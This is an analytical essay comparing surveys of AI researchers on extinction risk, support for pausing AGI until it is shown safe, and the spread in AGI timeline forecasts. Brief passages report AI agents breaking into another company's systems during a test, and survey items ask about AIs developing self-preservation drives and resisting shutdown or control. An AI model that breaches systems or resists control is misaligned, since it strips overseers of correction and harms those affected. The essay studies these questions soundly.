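For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% named existential risk.

The team, at University College London, collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. In the summer of 2024 they emailed a random sample of 99,516 of these people, without offering payment, and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of these, 3,718 included an answer to the open question. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, placing each answer in up to three.

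No single worry was very common. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). More people named hype as their greatest worry than named extinction. Another 4% of answers were about alignment and control, which safety researchers would usually see as part of the same problem as existential risk, but the two categories together make up at most about 7% of answers.

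This can be consistent with a median of 10%, because the two surveys measure different things. AI Impacts asks how likely an outcome is, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked people to choose their biggest worry. If every researcher put the chance of extinction at 10% but worried slightly more about misinformation, the median in the first survey would be 10% and nobody in the second would choose extinction.

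ESPAI respondents also rate how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought so of large-scale manipulation of public opinion, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. So these researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar outcome is 10%, also rank misinformation well above rogue AI as a concern, as the researchers in the other survey did.

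Both groups are also hopeful about AI. About 87% of the researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues thought that its benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In AI Impacts' 2023 ESPAI, 68% of respondents thought HLMI was more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey by Bao and others of 2,352 AI scientists, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits.

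The surveys are still somewhat in tension. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, and it would be odd to believe this firmly and worry more about fake videos. Some respondents may think of extinction as a problem for the distant future, and others may never have thought about it until AI Impacts asked them for a number. The 3% suggests that few of those who give a substantial risk have let it change how they think about AI, though it doesn't refute the 10%. This fits Shah's suspicion that researchers will readily say AGI might be bad without having much idea why.

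O'Donovan and colleagues think the ESPAI treats researchers as though they had special insight into the future. They also think that asking for a probability of catastrophe hides researchers' uncertainty and leaves no room for other ideas of risk. They point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk.

AI Impacts replies that it has little reason to please its funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. It also says that it spends much of what it raises on paying respondents, to reduce bias, and that invitations with different logos and affiliations get similar response rates. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely. But a sponsor's interests can greatly affect the results without dishonesty, because the sponsor chooses the questions. For example, if the survey had asked only the open question, the headlines would have been about how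 little researchers think about extinction.

The same applies to O'Donovan and colleagues, who think AI is much more like a normal technology than the public debate suggests and call their result a corrective to the focus on long-term risks. They chose a question on which any single worry was bound to score low.

AI Impacts thinks O'Donovan and colleagues' survey used worse methods than its own. It puts their response rate at 4%, and says they reported no attempt to measure non-response bias and discarded 20% of completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but they count everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people they analysed are 4.3% of those they invited, so AI Impacts is right about the response rate. Its complaint about discarded surveys looks weaker now that it has removed 23% of the responses from its own 2024 round. Either survey could be unrepresentative,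 but their main results don't conflict, so we don't need to choose between them.

### Catastrophes short of extinction

For a third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), two research groups at MIT asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to cyberattacks. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

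They used a much lower bar than the ESPAI. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A single bad hurricane can cause losses that large. An expert could expect several such catastrophes in the next few years and still be certain that humanity will survive them all. IDM mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

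The experts were also a different group. Besides AI researchers, they included policy advisers, technologists and governance specialists from 37 countries. In late 2025 they took part in a three-round Delphi study, giving anonymous ratings, reading each other's reasoning and then revising their answers. Their answers are presumably more considered than answers to the ESPAI, which takes a quarter of an hour. But they rated the likelihood and severity only of risks they specialised in, and specialists in a risk may well be the people who take it most seriously.

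When the experts chose their top three concerns from the list, their answers varied widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* ranks weapons and cyberattacks first, at only 26.8%, and power centralisation second, at 23.5%. Dangerous AI capabilities, one of the categories closest to the usual fears about AGI, got 21.6%. O'Donovan and colleagues found the same pattern with their open question, although the experts in *Prioritization* had three choices each and considered catastrophe quite likely.

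The experts also estimated the risks if people took cost-effective precautions. According to IDM, every risk fell, but five stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years, a level that is intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. The study is good evidence that experts consider AI dangerous in the ordinary sense. It is much weaker evidence that they consider AGI dangerous, because most of these catastrophes don't require AGI. Someone who mainly fears cyberattacks or mass unemployment has reason to want rules for existing AI systems, and may have no view on whether AGI would escape human control.

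### The researchers the survey misses

Portfolio reports that AI Impacts itself thinks staff of frontier developers are probably under-represented in the ESPAI. The survey finds respondents through their publications at the six venues, where these companies publish less and less. Checking for bias among the invited researchers cannot fix this, because many of the missing researchers were never invited.

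In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. SMARTmania took his estimate from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with current and former staff of the leading companies.

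But these are mostly safety specialists who have chosen to speak in public. Palisade admits that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are over-represented. Their colleagues who train the models may think very differently. The lack of data on their views is probably the survey's most serious weakness for predicting what the companies will do, but it matters less for judging opinion among conference authors, whom the ESPAI does reach.

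The answers are also nearly two years old. Since then, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents have broken into another company's systems during a test, and safety specialists have become far more frightened. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes people who once expected the worst dangers in perhaps a decade and now expect them within a few years. It stresses that they are a small group and that many of their premises are still strongly disputed, though some former sceptics now partly agree with them.

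In October 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a more recent but much smaller poll of 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that an AI system that can improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33% found this somewhat plausible, and only 8% found it not at all plausible. Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. "Major risk" is a much looser term than "extinction", and 103 people are too few to show whether the typical conference author has become more worried since 2024.

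## Would researchers hold AGI back until it is shown to be safe?

How much researchers worry about AGI is a poor guide to whether they would hold it back, because some may want to build it despite their worries and others may be happy to wait even if they aren't worried.

Several surveys have asked researchers about halting or slowing AI research, or about when to build AGI. None included a question about whether AGI, if dangerous, needs a safety argument before it is built. The closest question was asked in 2025, and 70% of respondents opposed its proposal.

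### Most researchers oppose a halt

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a learned society for AI researchers, released a report on the future of the field in March 2025. AIhub (2025) describes the report as the work of a panel of 24 experienced researchers. The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and received 475 responses. According to AAAI (2025), 67% of respondents worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about 20% were students.

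The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70% of respondents "oppose pausing research until safety mechanisms are in place". This is the strongest evidence against the claim that researchers agree dangerous AGI needs a safety argument before it is built, because most respondents opposed a pause that was explicitly tied to safety.

However, a respondent could accept the conditional and still have several good reasons to say no. The proposal was about research, which covers far more than building, and Shah's competition had already shown how much depends on the meaning of "build". A researcher who would never start the final training run of an unsafe AGI may still see no reason to stop studying how machines plan or learn. She may also think that nobody can work out how to make AGI safe without some of the research that a halt would forbid.

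The proposal is for researchers to stop whether or not they think AGI is dangerous, so anyone who thinks AGI is harmless should oppose it. Many respondents probably also thought there was no hurry, since 76% of them considered it unlikely that scaling up existing systems would produce AGI.

The condition for ending the halt may also have put people off. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes it as having methods for "fully controlling these systems". A safety argument only has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Even the safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched, with its limit of one in ten million a year, doesn't claim full control.

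RTInsights also describes the majority more loosely, saying that most people either didn't support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one. These are very different views. Suppose that 100 people answered, with 30 in favour of a halt and 70 against. If 25 of the 70 objected only because rivals would ignore it, then 55 of the 100 would have supported a halt that worked. The 25 is invented, but the example shows that a majority could share the proposal's aim even if most people opposed the proposal itself.

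Most respondents supported some restrictions. The Decoder reports that 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop, and RTInsights reports that most put systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of a race to AGI. In the survey's section on ethics and safety, about 61% supported regulation as a way to address AI safety.

The AAAI report itself comes closer to the conditional than its survey does. Its chapter on ethics and safety says in passing that it would be "morally wrong to build AI that has a significant chance of wiping out humanity", which the panel evidently thought needed little defence. But this statement doesn't specify who has the burden of proof. A developer could accept it and still build AGI as long as nobody had shown that the chance was significant, whereas the conditional requires someone to make the case for safety first. The survey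 also didn't include the statement.

It's also unclear how many people the 70% is based on, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. About 31% of them answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and just over 55% answered those on reasoning. If the share for AGI was between these, roughly 150 to 260 people answered. They may be unusually interested in AGI and keen to work on it.

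Even so, the result counts seriously against the view that the agreement would change what researchers do now. If most of them felt strongly that AGI must wait for safety, more than 30% would probably have supported a halt, even through a clumsy proposal. The result is much weaker evidence that they would build an AGI they believed to be dangerous.

A poll by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, suggests that the wording could matter a good deal. It found that 64% of US adults wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI, either ever or until there is proof that people can control it safely. SiliconANGLE (2025) puts the sample at 2,000. Because the question is about superhuman systems, people could agree without wanting to stop ordinary AI research. The 64% also includes people who would never allow superhuman AI, however good the safety argument, so it doesn't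 measure support for the proof requirement alone. Some of the gap between 64% and the AAAI result must reflect the fact that these respondents weren't researchers. Asking conference authors the same question would show how much.

### Slowing down is more popular

Researchers are more open to a slower pace. Tech Brew (2025) reports a survey, apparently the one by O'Donovan and colleagues, in which four in ten researchers said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. This is only mild evidence of caution, because even someone who wants AI to progress at 90% of the maximum speed would reject "as quickly as possible". In the same survey, 51% said that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI and 24% disagreed. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable could still want a safety argument first, but may doubt that asking for one will achieve much.

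According to Playtech, 39.2% of respondents to the Cybernews poll of October 2026 wanted the development of the most advanced AI systems to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. A small majority, 54.9%, therefore wanted either a slowdown or a temporary halt.

These percentages match 102 answers, of which 40 were for slowing down, 16 for a temporary halt and 26 for the current pace. For a random sample of that size, the usual margin of error is

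1.96 × √(0.549 × 0.451 ÷ 102) ≈ 0.097

or about ten percentage points either way. The true share of researchers who want restraint could then be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so the poll can't even establish that they are a majority.

The real uncertainty is larger, because Cybernews ran the poll online and nothing suggests that it used a random sample. It also accepted authors whose papers had not been peer-reviewed. About 44% of respondents were in Europe, 26% in Asia and 21% in North America, whereas more than half of the AAAI respondents were in North America. The poll also ran while warnings from current and former AI company staff were prominent in the news. Comparing it with the AAAI survey therefore does not show that researchers changed their minds between 2025 and 2026.

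The respondents' reasons are more revealing than the headline figure. Asked for the biggest danger of the next ten years, 37.9% chose people misusing AI and 28.2% chose its effects on society, such as concentrated power and economic disruption. Only 20.4% chose misalignment. Even if every one of that last group wanted to slow down or stop, at least a third of all respondents wanted restraint while fearing something else more:

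54.9% − 20.4% = 34.5%

Many of these researchers might not be satisfied by a good argument that AGI will do what its developers want, because they fear what the developers or other people will want it to do.

Researchers' views on how fast AGI should be developed also don't show whether they would require a safety argument before it is built. A company could take twice as long to build AGI and still not know whether it was safe. A researcher could want the field to move towards AGI as fast as possible but still insist on a safety case before the last step. The same caution applies to answers to the ESPAI's question about pace.

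### When should anyone build AGI?

A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), lets us compare what researchers want with what they believe about the danger. Its 111 respondents each had at least a year of experience in machine learning or a paper in a peer-reviewed venue. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them NeurIPS authors, plus around 100 PhD students and about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field carried out the project.

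He defined AGI as AI systems that are "better at STEM research than the best human scientists". This is a much higher bar than matching a skilled human, and it comes close to superintelligence, at least in science. He then asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" and offered four answers:

- never
- eventually, but not soon
- soon, though not at full speed
- at full speed, with ever more powerful and general systems

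Most safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon". People in industry were more divided. Field concludes that there was little consensus on timing within or between the groups.

The groups were tiny, so comparisons between them need some care. Field's percentages for each career match a sample of 86 people: 57 academics, 14 people in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others. He writes that "36" industry professionals preferred rapid development, which must mean 36%, or five of the 14, too few to support conclusions about the AI industry.

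None of the four answers mentions safety. A researcher who wants a safety argument first could choose "soon" if she expects one soon, or "eventually" if she thinks it will take decades. A researcher who thinks AGI will be harmless could agree that dangerous AGI would need a safety argument first and still choose the fastest option. Even "never" is hard to interpret, since someone might choose it because they think no safety argument could be good enough, or because they object to replacing human scientists however safely it is done.

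Field also asked for agreement with nine statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Five of them bear on holding AGI back. The first column of figures gives the share of all respondents who agreed, and the others give each group's average score:

| Statement | Agreed | Safety | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
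| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The last line looks like strong support for caution, but it's less impressive next to the first. If 77% say that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 42% say that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about, at least 19% must have agreed with both:

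77% + 42% − 100% = 19%

Some of these people may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't involve AGI. Others may think that concern is part of being a responsible researcher, as Shah suspected. The 14 people in industry were the least likely of all to call safety work a waste of time, which is more surprising because Rachbach thought that many researchers hated the idea of safety concerns slowing them down. They may not have encountered much safety work, or may have been thinking of the kind that makes a product more reliable.

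Field found that when people want AGI correlates strongly with how seriously they take the risk. Those who wanted it soon gave an average rating of 3.4 to the statement that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, while those who never wanted it gave 1.8. He describes two clusters of respondents, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an agent that may resist control.

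This is roughly what we would see if nearly everybody accepted the conditional. Those who think AGI is dangerous would want to wait, those who think it's a tool would want to proceed, and they would disagree about the danger. If many researchers rejected the conditional, we would expect many to think AGI is very dangerous and still want it as fast as possible. The correlation suggests that such people are fairly rare in Field's sample, but it doesn't show how rare. Even a strong correlation is compatible with a sizeable minority, and people may adjust their beliefs about the danger to suit the future they already want.

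At least one respondent came close to giving the usual reason for building dangerous AGI without showing that it is safe, which is that a rival might build it first. Asked what was wrong with a passage about AI risk, this person complained that the US was restricting AI development while "enemy nations" were overtaking it. If the respondent also thought AGI was dangerous, this would be a clear example of that reasoning.

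### Does learning the arguments make researchers more cautious?

Field thinks much scepticism about AI safety comes from not knowing the subject. He asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature. One was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Another was coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed.

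| Idea | Never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% |

Field writes in his abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, and The Right Questions repeated this figure. His detailed results show that it is too low, because the 21% are only those who knew the idea well or fairly well. About 16% more knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. Many respondents were also unfamiliar with specialised machine-learning terms. About 41% had never heard of, or had only heard of, Markov random fields, a standard way to model how variables depend on each other.

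Researchers can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Although 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. This is some evidence against Shah's suspicion that few AGI researchers understood the idea. In the conversations he imagined, he might have credited people who had never heard the term with understanding it, though agreeing with a survey statement is easier than raising the point unprompted.

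People who knew the safety literature better were more worried, but the link was weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The gap is more striking on the off-switch question, where only 15% of those who knew scalable oversight well agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But the safety researchers probably account for some of this. Their average score of 1.29 fits seven people whose answers total nine. Even one "agree" and six "strongly disagree" answers would total ten, so none of them can have agreed. If about 20 people knew scalable oversight well, 15% is three people. Without the seven safety researchers, who presumably all knew the term, three out of 13 agreed, or 23%. This is still well below 41%,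 but with only 13 people the difference could easily be chance.

The remaining link could run in either direction. Reading about instrumental convergence might persuade researchers that AGI is dangerous, or researchers who already find AGI frightening might seek out papers about it. The second explanation must account for some of the link, because ordinary machine-learning courses don't cover ideas like coherent extrapolated volition. Social circles could also cause both the familiarity and the worry, since people with friends in the safety community will pick up its vocabulary along with its concerns.

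Field ran an experiment that could in principle help separate these explanations. Participants rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short texts, which he assigned at random. One, by the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell, was about why advanced AI may pursue the wrong aims. Another, by the computer scientist Bill Joy, was mainly about other dangerous technologies. The third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of near-term AGI. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, served as a baseline because it didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

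They became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. They found Russell's text the most convincing, yet the choice of text made little difference to their views. Field takes this as a sign that people's worldviews are hard to shift.

The experiment is weak evidence for that, because only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each text, and each text took less than five minutes to read. Rachbach and Shah had guessed that a newcomer would need 30 minutes to an hour just to learn the main concerns, and changing one's mind about one's own field probably takes longer. The experiment counts against the hope that a brief explanation of the problem would be enough to make researchers want to hold AGI back, but it provides little evidence about the effect of a year of serious reading.

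### What experts on AGI governance agreed to

The widest agreement on record comes from people who already worked on AGI safety. In *New Survey* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 leading experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society whether AGI companies should adopt each of 50 practices. All but one of the practices had majority support.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that, on average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. No respondent disagreed that AGI companies should assess a model's risks before deploying it, test it for dangerous capabilities, or publish their alignment strategy.

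Agreement this broad matters, particularly because some of the respondents worked at the companies concerned. But requiring a company to assess risk is much weaker than requiring it to show that its system is safe. A company could assess its model, find a 20% chance of disaster, release it anyway, and still have followed this practice. The assessment is also only required before deployment, so the company could already have built the AGI. And it is easy to agree that companies should do something when the question leaves out what they would have to give up. A respondent can support all 50 practices without deciding what should happen if a competitor skips them.

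The survey is also a poor guide to opinion in machine learning as a whole. Schuett and colleagues sought the views of leading experts on AGI safety and governance, and almost everyone who joins that group already thinks AGI needs careful handling. The near-unanimous answers still show that risk assessments and dangerous-capability tests were uncontroversial among these specialists by 2023.

### What a signature shows

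One advantage of public statements over anonymous surveys is that signatories can be held accountable for the positions they endorse. The requests in the two best-known statements are very different.

The first was a single sentence, published in May 2023, calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement sets no condition on building AGI, so a company can sincerely make extinction risk a priority and continue to build AGI, as these three did.

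The Statement on Superintelligence, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. Hinton and Bengio signed this one too, as SiliconANGLE reported. The heads of the three companies were not among its signatories when it came out. They had said publicly that AI might cause extinction, so ignorance of the danger can't explain their absence, but signing would have meant calling for a ban on something their own companies were trying to build.

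But a researcher can refuse to sign and still accept the conditional, because signers endorse much more. They consider superintelligence dangerous enough to ban now, whereas the conditional applies only if AGI is dangerous. They want scientific consensus, whereas the conditional requires only a good argument, which may exist for years before most scientists accept it. They also want the public to have a say, which someone who cares only about safety may think unnecessary. Yann LeCun, another of the field's most prominent researchers, believes the probability of an AI catastrophe is effectively zero, according to Field. He has an obvious reason not to sign either statement, but could still agree that a dangerous AGI would need a safety argument. The AAAI respondents who thought a halt impossible to enforce would have a different reason to refuse.

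In a more recent and more cautious statement, AI company employees asked for help building the tools for a slowdown "if it ever becomes necessary" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

The number of signatures on any of these statements is weak evidence of how common a view is. Even if 1,000 of the 19,874 addresses AI Impacts wrote to in 2024 belonged to people who had signed a given statement, they would be only 5% of the total. The other 95% might disagree, might never have heard of the statement, or might like its aim but not its wording. A survey with a 10% response rate has a similar problem, but it at least records the answers of people who say no.

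Signatures are more informative about particular people. Shah wanted a consensus partly because governments and companies listen to prestigious researchers, and for that purpose Hinton and Bengio may count for more than several hundred conference authors. AAAI's report suggests that many of their colleagues have kept quiet because AI researchers, after decades of embarrassment over exaggerated promises, learned to avoid speculating about the future in public. A good number of leading academics have only recently broken this habit by signing statements such as the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. A missing signature may therefore reflect the habit as much as disagreement.

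## When do researchers expect AGI, and why are their dates decades apart?

In surveys, AI researchers give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart. In one survey, researchers who had published at conferences gave a 50% chance of one kind of human-level AI by 2042 and of another kind by 2098. One well-known forecasting group now expects AI to take over AI research in 2027.

Observers who think researchers already agree about safety say that researchers still disagree about, among other things, when AGI will arrive. Some of the spread in dates comes from disagreement about technology, but a surprising amount comes from the wording of the questions and the choice of respondents.

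### Who expects what

The largest group is the conference authors who answer the ESPAI. Portfolio gives both of their dates from December 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, and also "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records. A third group is 59 people who answered a survey before a 2026 summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk.

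The earliest dates come from people at frontier developers and from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) gives his own forecast in *Automating AI Research*. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* reports a goal that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in October 2025. The blogger thezvi quotes the AI Futures Project's update of November 2026 in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

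| Who | When | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | HLMI: unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Conference authors | December 2024 | Full automation of labour: machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that an AI system on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
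| The institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | AI could fully automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy | 2033 |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI could build its own successor with no human involvement | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 |
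| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | An AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |

The last three rows are about AI that does AI research, which is narrower than AGI, although people who expect it soon tend to expect AGI shortly afterwards. OpenAI's date is a goal rather than a forecast, and Altman said the company might completely fail to meet it. Lermen (2026) reasonably cautions readers to consider the context when commercial labs make public statements like these.

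In the table, the conference authors put HLMI eight years before the panel's experts put AGI, even though HLMI is the harder milestone. HLMI covers every task, including physical work such as plumbing, while the institute's AGI covers only non-physical work and may cost up to five times as much as a human. The earlier date may be partly because HLMI only has to be feasible, while the institute's AGI has to be on sale and most of the panel has to recognise it.

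The safety leaders' definition also includes physical jobs, and some of them said this led them to give later dates. Their median is still early, probably because people who think AGI is a century away rarely choose to work on AGI safety.

Even among these leaders, expected AGI dates were only weakly related to risk estimates. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, but the correlation was −0.25, so the dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

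The institute's dates are also easy to misquote, because they come with a condition. Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree AGI exists before 2100, and 2050 is the median date only if that happens. Without the condition, AGI becomes more likely than not in the year when the conditional probability reaches

0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%

The experts gave a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, so this is around 2057. That date is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

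The early end of the forecast matters more for safety than the median. The experts gave a conditional chance of 25% by 2039, or about 20% without the condition. If one of them accepts that dangerous AGI needs a safety argument first, and expects the argument to take 15 years to work out, a median of 2050 still leaves roughly a one in five chance that AGI arrives before the argument is ready.

### How the ESPAI date moved

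According to Portfolio, researchers in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The wait until the 50% date fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, but AI Impacts also drew respondents from more publication venues in 2023, which could account for some of the shift. The wider pool can't explain all of it, because the date moved another five years closer in 2024, when the venues stayed the same.

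*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* gives 2060 for the 2022 round, which makes the shift 13 years instead of 12. The difference doesn't affect the trend and probably comes from the calculation. Analysts get the date by fitting a curve to everyone's answers, so a slightly different starting point or method could easily move it by a year.

### Why full automation comes 56 years later

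An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore come no later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but respondents put full automation 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though they think the different definitions and questions may explain part of it.

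One possibility is that the two questions bring different things to mind. "Every task" may make researchers think of the tests on which AI has improved quickly. "Every occupation" may make them think of nurses, judges and priests, whose work involves trust and responsibility that nobody would list as a task. Both questions are about whether someone could build the machines, not whether anyone would want to use them, but that's easy to forget when imagining a machine in one of these jobs.

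People may also find it easier to think of an exception among occupations than among tasks. Full automation requires the last occupation to be automated, so a respondent needs to think of only one job that is hard to automate to answer "2100". The date for tasks also depends on the last one to be automated, but few people could name that task.

AI Impacts asked only some of the participants the HLMI question. Respondents who saw only one of the questions had no chance to notice that the answers conflict, which could explain why the inconsistency persists but not what caused it.

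Whatever its cause, the gap weakens the idea that researchers disagree mainly about when AGI will arrive. In December 2024, the same community of conference authors gave dates of 2042 and 2098, depending on the wording of the question. Two headlines that each quoted one of these dates would seem to describe opposing camps.

### How analysts turn guesses into a date

AI Impacts asks some respondents for the years by which a milestone will have a given probability of happening, and asks others for the probability that it will happen by given years. Either way, each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions into one, as Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, and both steps require judgement.

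To see why the first step matters, suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance of full automation within 50 years, and that this is the highest probability she gives. She has never named a 50% date, so the analyst has to work one out. If her probability keeps rising at the same steady rate, it reaches 50% after

50 × (0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 62.5 years

If the analyst instead assumes the same chance of success in every year that it hasn't yet happened, the answer is

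50 × (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.6) ≈ 68 years

A curve that levels off could put the date centuries away, or never reach 50% at all.

The second step can matter just as much. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI arriving by 2042 at 95%, 40% and 15%, their average is 50%. An analyst who averages the curves will then report 2042 as the 50% date, even though only one of the three thinks HLMI is more likely than not by then. An analyst who takes the middle answer gets 40% and will report a later year.

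These choices can't fully explain the gap between HLMI and full automation, since analysts presumably treat both sets of answers the same way. They probably affect the later date more, because many respondents' own answers may end well before 2098.

### Are today's methods enough?

Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone answered the same question. Most AAAI respondents doubted that scaling up existing systems would produce AGI. Playtech reports that in the Cybernews poll of October 2026, 52.4% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

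Needing a breakthrough doesn't have to mean a long wait. In the same poll, 66% said that AGI already exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 18% of respondents must have held both views:

66.0% + 52.4% − 100% = 18.4%

Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon, perhaps with AI's help. The poll is small, but it is a reason not to treat doubts about current methods as a forecast that AGI is far away.

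### Frontier companies and universities

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger looked more closely at the reasons for these disagreements. In August and September 2025 they interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits.

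The interviews covered AI that helps develop better AI, and whether this could cause an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI builds a more capable one faster than the last, eventually without human help. Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Their most common reason was that it would speed up all the other risks.

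They largely agreed on how it would happen. Seventeen described AI getting better at coding first, then taking over parts of research, and finally running whole projects. They disagreed about the obstacles. Those at frontier developers mostly expected gradual improvement to be enough, while academics more often saw obstacles that only new ideas would overcome.

Much of this depended on the difference between having a good research idea and carrying it out, which 15 of them brought up. One PhD student doubted that current language models could produce an idea that changes the field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance. Two others thought AI could generate plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating what a PhD student does.

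The two groups also work in very different cultures. Staff at frontier developers regularly discuss these scenarios, and their managers encourage it. One staff member recalled seeing earlier arguments against rapid progress turn out to be false. Academics were as wary of bold predictions as the AAAI report suggested, and one said that a researcher who raises an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

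It is hard to know which group to trust more. Believers often leave universities to join frontier developers, so these companies would employ many believers even if working there changed nobody's mind. More sceptical interviewees added that the companies depend on investors and so have an incentive to exaggerate.

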